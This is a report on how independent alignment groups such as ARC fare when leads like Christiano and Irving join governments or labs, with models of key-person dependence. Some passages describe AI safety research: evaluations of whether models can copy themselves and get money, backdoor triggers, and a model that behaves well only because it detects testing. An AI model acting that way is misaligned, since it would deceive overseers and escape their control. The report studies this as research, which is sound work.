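# What happens to independent alignment organizations when their leads join governments or frontier labs

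## The organizations and the moves

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The problem arises because a language model's behavior comes from training rather than written rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the finished model can act toward a goal that even its makers struggle to identify. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, describes the aim as training models to be helpful and honest. It expects current methods to go badly wrong once computers and datasets grow large enough.

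Most of the people relevant to this report have moved among frontier labs, governments and independent alignment organizations, though universities also do some alignment work. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments run institutes that test those models and advise officials about them. An independent alignment organization belongs to neither a lab nor a government, and is usually a nonprofit.

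Since 2023, several people who led alignment research have taken posts in government or at frontier labs, and some have since come back. Most of the evidence about what happens afterward comes from two careers. Paul Christiano founded ARC, left it for the US government and returned in 2026. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British government and then started a nonprofit. Both cases raise concerns about key-person dependence, the share of a group's work that would stop or get worse if one named person left. If enough groups lost their leads and did not recover, the independent sector might lose, for a long time, the capacity to choose and pursue research that labs and governments would not do.

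### What a lead does

A lead chooses a group's research problems and judges its results. Some leads also manage the staff and budget, while others leave that to a colleague.

An episode from Irving's years at OpenAI illustrates the job. He was interested in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that the honest side has the advantage. He hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who tested the idea with people in place of models. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, her debaters argued over physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed flaws in the procedure and ran more debates until she found a flaw she could not fix. A dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error, which left the judge with no good reason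 to reject it. Irving still considers this an unsolved obstacle for a whole family of methods. Someone had to decide that debate was worth the effort, and later that the last flaw was a deep one rather than another bug, and it is hard to write down for a successor how to make such decisions.

Resolution, the nonprofit Irving helped found, uses the term "research taste" for the ability to tell which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running. Its founders think people acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship.

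The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects a proposed algorithm as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story about how it would fail. This lets researchers discard most ideas on paper without building them, but ARC acknowledges that it may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. The method also seems to depend heavily on the judgment of whoever decides which stories are plausible. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an anonymous visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work.

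### Money, access and freedom to publish

A frontier lab funds alignment research with the same money that pays for its products. This gives researchers stable support in a difficult setting. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that most people at the labs mean well, but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution.

Independent groups depend largely on philanthropy, sometimes on a single donor. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. It lists Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, as the only source of money at the start. Few independent alignment groups operate on that scale. When Resolution launched, its founders knew of no large alignment organization focused on theory.

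Government institutes give some of their public money to outsiders. The UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (the "UK institute" from here on), runs a grant program called the Alignment Project. It has therefore employed alignment researchers while also funding independent ones. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* put the commitments from an international coalition at about 29 million Canadian dollars when Canada joined. Resolution, whose founders include people from the team that ran the program, gives a figure of £30 million.

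Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (the "US institute" below), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Christina Knight, who worked there, told Lawfare that the Commerce Secretary announced the institute in November 2023 and that the government established it the following February. It was still small when the political scientist Rob Reich joined in April 2024, on the same day as Christiano. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich recalled being roughly its fifth hire.

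Labs have a clear advantage in access to models. Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, named two kinds of work that go most smoothly inside a company: full-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and research that needs full "white-box" access to the most capable models, meaning the freedom to inspect their internal workings as well as their answers. Outside groups have to negotiate for access, and Resolution's founders expect that labs may refuse to share their newest models with organizations that have not invested heavily in security. A lab may sometimes be unable to share a model because other parties also decide who gets access. Government institutes fall somewhere between labs and outside groups. Testing frontier models is a central part of their job, but their staff still work on systems that others have built and control.

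When Irving left DeepMind, he believed roughly that the important alignment research belongs inside the labs. He now calls that "a bad take". He says that lab researchers drift toward problems where their access gives them an edge, that cultural preferences and some groupthink narrow the range further, and that nobody knows whether the remaining strategies will be enough. He wrote this while preparing to start an independent organization, so he had a stake in the conclusion. But he was also retracting his own earlier view after working in both settings, and I would not dismiss that.

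Publishing is a separate difficulty. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that Christiano complained in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that companies hold the key information. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, began as a project inside ARC. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and could not publish the results. However, The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* cites a METR assessment, dated 5 November 2026, of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. If that assessment came from the same visit, the restriction probably applied to the underlying data and not to the overall conclusion.

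Labs can also restrict what people say after they leave. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, a reader asked Christiano about OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which reportedly barred former staff from disparaging the company. He confirmed he had signed it but disagreed with the reader's source about the agreement's legal and practical effect. He also said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST.

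People also seem to say less publicly after joining government, though the restraint is less formal. Another commenter in that discussion had the impression that Christiano largely stopped posting on LessWrong around the time he entered government. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), also regretted how little Christiano had published in recent years. Neither remark shows that the job was the cause. Resolution's founders gave freedom of speech as a reason for staying outside the labs. If their research finds only obstacles to alignment, they want to be able to say so loudly. By default, they publish openly and quickly after a review for possible misuse.

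### The moves in order

| Date | Person | Move | Kind of organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Christiano | Leads alignment research at OpenAI | Frontier lab |
| Late 2010s | Irving | Leads the Reflection Team at OpenAI | Frontier lab |
| 2021 | Christiano | Founds ARC | Independent |
| Until December 2023 | Irving | Leads the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind | Frontier lab |
| December 2023 | Irving | Accepts a post at the UK institute | Government |
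| April 2024 | Irving | Starts there as a research director; later becomes chief scientist | Government |
| April 2024 | Christiano | Becomes head of AI safety at the US institute | Government |
| May 2026 | Irving | Announces his departure from the UK institute | Government |
| June 2026 | Irving | Launches the nonprofit Sequent with colleagues; they soon rename it Resolution | Independent |
| Summer 2026 (announced 4 August) | Christiano | Returns to ARC as executive director | Independent |
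| September 2026 | Christiano | Joins the OpenAI Foundation board | Nonprofit that controls a frontier lab |

Some of these dates are less exact than they look in a table. Irving accepted his government post months before he started it, and spent the interval on travel and some mathematics. The name change took two weeks. Irving explained that a friend's startup was already called Sequent.

Christiano also kept ties to government after returning to ARC. An undated biography, MATS's *Paul Christiano*, describes him as a technical adviser at CAISI who "previously ran" ARC, so he seems to have held an advisory title at CAISI before he took up ARC's leadership again. His own website now lists both roles. By November 2026 he had a third role, at the OpenAI Foundation, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) noted. The foundation,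 OpenAI's nonprofit parent, made him a director of its own board and a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards.

Christiano and Irving took government posts at nearly the same time, but only Christiano's move took a lead away from an independent organization. He left ARC, a nonprofit he had founded, which had to carry on without him. Irving left a team at Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, so including him in a count of alignment leads who entered government in 2023 and 2024 would overstate the loss to the independent sector. His effect on independent groups came in 2026, when he left the UK institute and brought researchers from government and from Timaeus, an existing nonprofit, into a new nonprofit.

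### Why they entered government

Irving explained his move by writing that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He was hopeful that many technical approaches would work given enough time, but each still had conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. If time is scarce, it helps to bring the risks and uncertainties into the open, so that governments can make informed decisions and help competing developers coordinate on safer ones.

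He also argued that one more senior researcher would do the most good in technical work close to policy. He thought all of AI safety was short of people, but this work was shorter still, particularly of experienced researchers. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the UK institute was the better choice. He was arguing only for more researchers at the margin, and said it would be bad if every technical safety researcher went into policy-adjacent work. He was comparing government with safety teams in labs, so his argument doesn't settle whether the lead of an independent group should make the same move, since that person's absence might do more harm.

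Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a lab makes models safer, but it can also speed up AI progress overall. Irving thought the usual defense of such work was correct in many cases, but was still uneasy living with it day to day.

The job was fairly open when he took it. The institute already had people testing models for dangerous capabilities, so he asked what would be left for him to do. When someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard with topics. At first he worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and in particular on the risk of people losing control of it. In *Reflections on AISI* he estimated that safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advising at the start, and that by the end about 20% went to alignment and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams.

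The record on Christiano is much thinner. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives the government's side but contains no statement from him. Raimondo said the institute needed the country's top talent to reduce the risks of AI and harness its benefits. The department cited his founding of ARC, his part in starting independent tests of frontier models, and his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) repeats his duties and gives no personal reason for the move.

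In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it rose to the occasion. He also argued that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. That sounds close to Irving's case for government, but Christiano wrote it more than two years after his own government appointment and did not connect the argument to that appointment. None of these documents gives his own reasons for going into government in 2024.

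Christiano's documented duties there were to design and run tests of frontier models, chiefly for capabilities relevant to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, whereas ARC was trying to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. His government job gave him no evident role in that research.

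## How to measure a group's dependence on its lead

Measuring a group's dependence on its lead means listing the parts of the lead's job and asking who else could do each one. For example, how much ARC lost when Christiano left for government depends on which parts of the work only he could do, and a staff list doesn't show that.

### Testing the parts of the job

The lead's job has roughly six parts: choosing problems, judging results, supervising junior researchers, attracting recruits, raising money, and maintaining access to labs and officials. A group can lose one of these and keep the rest. For instance, if a colleague already knows the donors, the group may keep raising money long after it has stopped coming up with good ways to use it.

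A board can test each part while the lead is still there. These tests are suggestions rather than established practice.

| Part of the job | Test before a departure | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Each senior researcher writes next year's research plan unaided, and outside experts read the plans without names | Only the lead's plan seems worth funding |
| Judging results | For three months, everyone writes down a verdict on each new result before the lead speaks | Colleagues often miss flaws that the lead catches |
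| Supervising juniors | Each junior researcher names the people who have read their work closely in the past month | The lead is the only name |
| Attracting recruits | Recent hires say whether they would have come without the lead, and a colleague runs the next hiring round | Strong candidates lose interest |
| Raising money | The board asks each main funder whether it would renew a grant under a named successor | The funder will commit only to the lead |
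| Access to labs and officials | Someone other than the lead makes the next request to each important contact | Replies stop, or an agreement turns out to be a personal favor |

The unaided research plan is probably the most informative of these tests, and the easiest to spoil. For a plan to count as unaided, the lead can't comment on drafts or even mention a favorite problem in conversation. The plans needn't resemble the lead's own. The board is looking for a plan that an outside expert would support, written by someone who can explain what the group should stop doing. The field is so small that the experts may recognize who wrote an anonymous plan, so the results deserve somewhat less weight.

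The ability to judge results is harder to test because the right answer may take years to emerge. The board can at least keep written verdicts and check them later. It can also ask researchers to judge old results whose outcome is now known, such as a proof that turned out to have a gap, provided the researchers haven't already heard the outcome.

An easier test is to send the lead on a six-week holiday without email. This would soon show which junior researchers have no other supervisor. It would show little about whether the group can choose problems without the lead, since the group would spend the six weeks on problems the lead had already chosen.

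Funding may be the quickest part to check. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, so its board could learn most of what it needs to know by asking Coefficient Giving whether it would keep funding the group if the lead left.

### A group of three

If a group has three permanent researchers, including its lead, the lead's departure cuts its headcount by a third. It cuts the group's capacity by a third only if the three are interchangeable, and leads are rarely interchangeable with their colleagues.

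A board can get a better estimate by giving each part of the work a weight, w, for how much the group's results depend on it, with the weights adding up to 100%. It then estimates the share, d, of each part that the group would lose if the lead left. Key-person dependence is the sum of w × d across all parts. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Hands-on research is added to the six parts of the lead's job because the lead of a small group usually does some of it.

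| Part of the work | Weight | Loss if the lead alone has the judgment | Loss if colleagues share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on research | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Choosing problems | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Judging results | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| Supervising juniors | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Attracting recruits | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| Raising money | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Access to labs and officials | 5% | 80% | 40% |
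| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **56%** | **24%** |

If only the lead has the judgment to choose problems and assess results, the group loses far more than a third of its capacity when the lead leaves, and those two tasks account for half of that loss. The group loses less than a third if colleagues share that judgment, partly because meetings and fundraising had already taken the lead away from hands-on research.

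The sum's main weakness is that it treats the parts as separate. Judgment seems to multiply the value of labor more than it adds to it, since two good researchers who spend a year on a hopeless problem produce very little.

A second calculation includes the quality of the group's choices. Suppose all three researchers do equal amounts of work, and let r be the quality of the group's choices after the lead leaves divided by their quality before. The group keeps two thirds of its labor, so it loses 1 − (2/3) × r of its useful output. If its choices are as good as before, r is 1 and the loss is 33%. If they are half as good, the loss is 67%. A successor whose choices are one and a half times as good would make up the loss. Hiring a replacement restores the labor, but it restores the quality of the choices only if the new person also has good judgment.

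The weighted sum is still useful for deciding which part of the job to hand over first. I trust the product more for estimating the total loss.

### When a scientist dies

Comparing a group before and after an ordinary departure is a poor way to estimate r. The lead may have left because the group was already in trouble, or because it was doing well enough to spare them. Economists have therefore studied deaths, which usually have little to do with how well the collaboration was going.

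*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It identified 5,267 coauthors on US medical faculties and matched 5,064 of them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. The coauthors' output, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited, fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the dead scientist. The decline took three to four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering.

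In *Team-specific capital and innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found a larger loss among more typical inventors. They used US tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors had similar records but had not died. After eight years, the survivors' earnings were 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. This gap also opened slowly. The survivors may have become less productive at once, but inventing something and filing a patent typically takes more than a year, so much of the damage did not show in the first year's numbers.

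Money and introductions are easier to replace than ideas, so it matters to a board which of these scientists lose when a coauthor dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues found that coauthors' output did not fall significantly more when the dead scientist had ties to the panels that award federal health grants, or had connected many other scientists. Output did fall by roughly a further 11% among the quarter of coauthors whose subjects overlapped most with the dead scientist's. There was weaker evidence of larger losses after the death of a heavily cited scientist. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out every kind of help with careers, such as influence over journal editors. If they are right, the lead's role in choosing problems deserves a heavy weight in measuring a group's dependence.

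The two studies disagree about whether closer collaborators lose more. Jaravel and colleagues found larger losses among people who had shared more of their patents with the person who died. Collaborators' patents fell by about 9% overall, but those made without that person fell by only about 3%, so most of the loss was in joint work. Inventors at the same employer who had never co-invented with the person who died had no measurable loss. Azoulay and colleagues found that close and recent coauthors did not fare significantly worse than casual ones.

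Differences between the samples may explain this. The coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* were faculty members who often ran their own laboratories. On average, nine years had passed since their last paper with the dead scientist, and only about 12% worked at the same institution. An alignment group more closely resembles the close-knit inventor teams, because its members work with the lead every week. The lead's seniority may also make the loss larger. Among the lowest-earning quarter of surviving inventors, Jaravel and colleagues estimated that losing a co-inventor from the top quarter cost about $6,600 a year, compared with about $2,700 for one from the bottom quarter. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

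In the group of three, an 8% fall in what each remaining researcher achieves would bring the total loss to 39%, and a 15% fall would bring it to 43%. The 8% and 15% figures come from medicine and patents, and the totals assume that the lead did an equal share of the work. Still, they suggest that headcount understates the loss in a typical case, though by much less than in the invented group where only the lead had the judgment.

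When a lead leaves, the field may fare better than the group. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used an algorithm that finds papers on similar topics to define a small subfield around each of a scientist's recent papers, then compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 whose leading scientists were alive. After a death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, which made up for the decline within five years.

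Most of these newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but they drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. The number of newcomers' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%. Hardly any of the dead scientists had sat on grant panels or edited journals in their last years, so outsiders had probably been reluctant, rather than unable, to compete with them.

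It isn't clear that alignment would see the same influx. The newcomers' total output did not grow, which implies that they moved from other topics. Medicine has many people who can move, since US medical schools and academic medical centers alone have more than 200,000 faculty members. Irving thought every part of AI safety was short of people, so an outsider who took up one neglected alignment problem might leave another unattended. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organize research differently.

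### How a job move differs

A death is final and often sudden, whereas people choose and announce their job moves and can later reverse them. Irving had about four months between accepting his government post and starting it. That would be long enough to introduce a successor to donors and officials, but probably not to teach someone how to choose problems.

There is a little evidence on whether advance warning helps. About half of the 452 scientists in the study of subfields died after a long illness, so they could have prepared close colleagues to take over, which the authors call "intellectual estate planning". Outsiders moved into those subfields after both sudden and expected deaths, but this doesn't show whether warning reduced the collaborators' losses.

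Leads who change jobs can still answer their old group's questions. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) tracked 9,483 elite life scientists, 2,894 of whom moved to a distant academic institution. Researchers near the old workplace kept citing the movers' earlier papers almost as often as before. MIT News reported that this lasted for at least a decade, while citations near the new workplace rose by about 50%. But patents from the old location cited the movers' work less. Published ideas seem to survive a move fairly well, but applying them in practice may depend more on having the person nearby.

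Citations don't show whether the movers' former colleagues kept doing good work. The study also excluded scientists who left for industry, so it offers little guidance on leads who join frontier labs. Studies of professors who leave for industry are a closer match for those cases.

A group that still calls its former lead every week may look independent when it isn't, and the calls may have to stop if the lead's new job creates a conflict of interest. If the lead might return, staff may put off hard decisions, and a successor may hesitate to end the lead's favorite project.

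Some departures could do more harm than the lead's death would, because a departing lead can take colleagues along. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who depended on their teams later produced fewer and less influential patents, but inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. If a lead leaves with two close colleagues, the old group may lose their teamwork to the new employer.

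Ordinary departures can also change what a group works on. *Can Opportunity Emerge From Disarray?* (Tzabbar and Kehoe, 2014) examined biotechnology firms that lost star scientists between 1972 and 2003. After the losses, the firms did less work on their existing lines of research and explored more new ones. This shift to new lines was weaker when the star had done much of the firm's inventing and stronger when the star had collaborated widely. The departures weren't random, so some firms may already have been changing direction. Still, the results are a reason not to treat every change of agenda as a failure.

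The studies of deaths probably overstate the harm to contacts and supervision, because a departing lead has time to hand these over. They are likely more accurate about the loss of ideas, which few people can pass on in a few months.

### Telling whether a handover worked

Five measures cover most of what a board would want to know after a handover: staff retained, output, funding, agenda and the successor's real authority. The thresholds are again suggestions.

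| Measure | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff retained | The board knows who has left and why | Most senior researchers are still there | The group has hired good people who never worked under the old lead |
| Output | Every unfinished project has an owner | Projects chosen since the departure are under way | Outside experts rate the results of those projects as highly as earlier work |
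| Funding | Existing funders have confirmed their grants | The group has money for at least another year | The successor has won or renewed a major grant |
| Agenda | The successor has written a research plan | The group is following the plan, or has recorded why it changed | The successor can defend the agenda, old or new, to outside experts |
| Successor's authority | The successor controls hiring and the budget | The successor has made a major decision that the old lead might have made differently | Staff and funders no longer take major decisions to the old lead |

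Retention percentages are misleading in small groups. If one of two remaining researchers leaves, retention falls to 50%, which could reflect a collapse or a planned move to graduate school. The board should consider each departure individually and count separately anyone who followed the lead to the new job.

Output needs a similar correction, because most papers published in the first year after the lead leaves come from projects the lead chose and reveal little about the successor. Only projects that began after the departure show how good the group's own judgment is.

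A new agenda counts as a success if the group chose it deliberately. The simplest evidence is a dated document, written before the change, that gives the reasons. If the group drifted to whatever a funder or a new recruit wanted, it has lost the ability to choose its own problems, even if the new work is respectable. Keeping the old agenda out of habit is also a bad sign, but it is harder to spot.

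Averaging the five measures into one score would hide the most important failures. A group could keep all its staff and money while its old lead still made its decisions, and that handover would be incomplete whatever the successor's title. Authority is therefore worth checking first.

Two years may also be too short. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues found that coauthors of scientists who died took three to four years to show a clear decline, perhaps because they were still using up the dead scientist's last ideas. Christiano returned to ARC a little over two years after his government appointment, so ARC's record can show whether the group kept functioning without him, but probably not whether it would eventually have run short of ideas.

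## Handing over to a colleague: the Alignment Research Center

ARC's evaluations team became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. Christiano left for the US institute in April 2024, and his colleague Jacob Hilton took charge of the theorists who remained.

### The evaluations team goes first

Before the split, ARC had two largely separate groups. Christiano led the theory team. Beth Barnes, who had run the debate experiments at OpenAI, led ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals became the nonprofit METR, which described 2023 as its first full year of operation, so ARC Evals probably began in 2022.

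Barnes's team wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, get money and make copies of itself. A researcher would connect the model to a remote computer and a web browser and give it a task, such as installing a good open-source language model. The researcher checked each action before letting it run. If the model tried to send an email, the message went to someone on the team, who answered as the recipient might have. The best public models of the time seemed to fail at fairly basic steps.

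The team worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to do this, whereas the theorists could do most of their work at a whiteboard. ARC Evals named Christiano as an adviser, along with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving. But it described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and took the name METR on 4 December. It gave the end of its incubation period as the reason for leaving. Christiano's government appointment became public on 16 April 2024, more than four months after the name change, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). He may have been thinking about government before then, but METR did not connect the two events, and a project with its own head, staff and partners had enough reason to become independent.

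METR has since changed its management more than once. Emma Abele joined as chief of staff in March 2023 and gradually took on more of growing and managing the team, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. In April 2024 she moved from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Abele has been on leave since February 2025, though METR still lists her as an adviser and board member. Barnes is now chief executive, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. METR's *Chris Painter* lists Painter as president, responsible for relations with governments and labs.

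Barnes led either the research or the whole organization throughout, so METR changed managers without losing her. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

The split left Hilton with a smaller job, running a group with a few theorists, one research agenda and whatever funding came with them. He did not have to negotiate with companies over access to unreleased models, protect their secrets or manage a growing team of engineers. ARC is therefore a fairly easy test of whether a group can outlast its lead, since the part of the organization that relied most on outside contacts had already left under its own leader.

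### Who was left

According to *ARC is hiring!*, the theory team consisted of only Christiano and Mark Xu in early 2022. By 2023 Hilton had joined them. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, written for a hiring round that year, described a team "led by Paul Christiano" with two other permanent members and up to three temporary ones. In January 2024 ARC added a note that it had paused hiring until the second half of the year.

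Hilton's background was similar to Christiano's. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique Christiano was known for. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* calls him ARC's executive director, a title he held by December 2025. He also sat on the board. He most likely took over around the time Christiano went to the US institute, though the exact date is unclear.

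| Date | Researchers | Number without Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2: Christiano, Xu | 1 |
| 2023 | 3: Christiano, Xu, Hilton | 2 |
| 2025 | 4 permanent staff, possibly including operations | 4 at most |
| January 2026 | 5 full-time | 5 |
| September 2026 | 5 full-time: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Mike Winer | 4 |

The last column shows that the number of ARC researchers other than Christiano more than doubled while he was away, then fell slightly. The total was five in both January and September 2026, but the people changed. Eric Neyman and George Robinson were on the January list and had gone by September, when ARC listed Christiano again. Someone else must have joined full-time in between, probably Winer, a physicist who still had a postdoctoral post in Princeton in December 2025.

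Two departures from a group of five is a lot, but a staff list doesn't show why people left. Robinson still used an ARC address on a paper in May 2026, so he left within a few months of Christiano's return, either before or after it. It matters a good deal whether he and Neyman left because the group lacked direction, because they disagreed with the new direction, or for unrelated reasons.

Xu's departure may have mattered more. He was ARC's only researcher besides Christiano in early 2022, and he was still publishing its work in September 2024, but he isn't on the list from September 2026. Of the three permanent researchers in 2023, only Hilton was at ARC before, during and after Christiano's absence.

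Hiring was slow at first. ARC paused it again in April 2025 and expected to reopen around August. By the end of that year it had resumed recruiting, usually by inviting people for a ten-week visit and offering some of them permanent jobs. A small group can supervise only a few visitors at a time, so the pauses may have been due more to limits on senior staff's time than to a lack of candidates or money.

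The job advertisements may also reflect a change in how people worked. In 2023 ARC told applicants that they would mostly work alone and check in with a research adviser, perhaps twice a week. Its 2025 advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, no longer mentioned an adviser and described a typical researcher as spending about a quarter of their time collaborating with others. Both versions invited new staff to help decide the group's priorities at a weekly meeting. Advertisements are weak evidence, but supervision would change in roughly this way if a group stopped relying on one or two senior people.

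### A plan in two people's heads

The agenda Hilton took over began with a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a company trains a model to predict what a security camera will show, to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even though it internally represents that the money is gone. ARC wanted a way to train models to report such facts honestly.

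ARC's proposed solution was to find a mathematical explanation of why a network behaves as it does. A computer would build the explanation during training, and no human would need to be able to read it. The two main uses ARC had in mind were estimating the probability of a catastrophe too rare to show up in tests and detecting when a model got a good result for an unusual reason, such as the tampered camera. ARC called the second use mechanistic anomaly detection.

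Several pieces of this work came out in the months after Christiano left. Xu published a long post on estimating rare failures in September 2024, and a paper on estimating low probabilities in language models followed in October. That paper later received a spotlight at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. ARC's paper on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. Christiano had helped set the direction of most of this work, so it is mainly evidence that the team could finish what it had started.

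On 23 October 2024 Hilton published an overview of ARC's research. He explained that a more unified vision lay behind the recent papers, although some of them could be justified separately. Writing this down mattered because even ARC's staff had found the vision hard to learn.

David Matolcsi's experience shows how hard it was to put ARC's research plan into words. He worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, about half a year under Christiano and the rest after Christiano had left for government. Soon after arriving, he noticed that ARC had never written down many of its central questions, and he volunteered to do it. He kept putting it off. Each time he tried to describe the plan, he still couldn't do it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who had the fullest picture. He thought his own failure to deliver was a large part of why ARC had explained itself so little in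 public.

Matolcsi's account is probably the best direct evidence of key-person dependence at ARC. He was a capable researcher who had worked there for more than a year, with his colleagues' encouragement, and he could not reproduce the reasoning behind the agenda. He ended up skeptical of the plan, and wondered whether it was hard to explain because parts of it didn't exist yet. Whether the reasoning was sound or had gaps, a successor would have had trouble, because the two people who held most of it and were best placed to fill any gaps soon left.

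After leaving ARC, Matolcsi set out his doubts in three posts, which GreaterWrong's *alignment research center* dates to between 30 April and 2 May 2025. He worried mainly about facts that a model picks up from its training data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people usually do, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. Any method of explaining networks has to accept some such facts without explanation. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as another such fact, it will miss a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Matolcsi did not think ARC had a good way to decide which facts to accept without explanation.

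He raised a related problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A program looking for the best explanation could then use up its budget wastefully rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached the parts of the model that might be deceptive. He thought that ARC often postponed hard questions by saying it would return to them after solving the problem of unexplained facts, and that it had little idea how to solve that problem.

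The Alignment Research Center took this criticism well and recommended the posts to its readers. In the comments, an ARC researcher first defended a more modest version of the agenda but, after discussing it with colleagues, conceded that Matolcsi was basically right that ARC could not avoid the problem in any realistic use. The researcher also said the team's main job was now to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

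That is a healthy sign for a group that has lost its lead, because it shows people changing their minds about the agenda in response to an argument. A less encouraging sign in the same discussion is that, a year after Christiano left, the ARC researcher still treated his confidence as a reason for ARC's. The researcher remarked that Christiano still seemed to think every obstacle could be overcome, so ARC would hopefully get to the bottom of them eventually.

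### Beating random samples

In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around the more specific goal of predicting a network's average behavior more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. This is the biggest decision the group made while Christiano was away, so it is better evidence about the handover than any of the 2024 papers.

Suppose a network receives random inputs and a second program labels each output as catastrophic or not. The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the network many times and count. A few million runs will give a rough answer if catastrophes happen once in a million runs, but counting is impractical if they happen once in a billion billion. Even at that rate, a widely used model might eventually receive an input that causes one.

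Neyman, who was then at ARC, gave a simple example of how to do better. Imagine that a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold together, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately with about a million runs, for a total of roughly 3 million.

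The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. To rule this out, the method needs a reliable account of how the network works inside. Neyman acknowledged that the example was simplistic and that the structure of real networks would be far more complicated, probably too complicated for a person to follow. ARC wants an algorithm that can use an explanation of that structure even if no person can understand the explanation.

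The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, makes this more exact. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its outputs. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters, because otherwise it could be a giant table of answers. The estimator also has to work for randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just be a single result.

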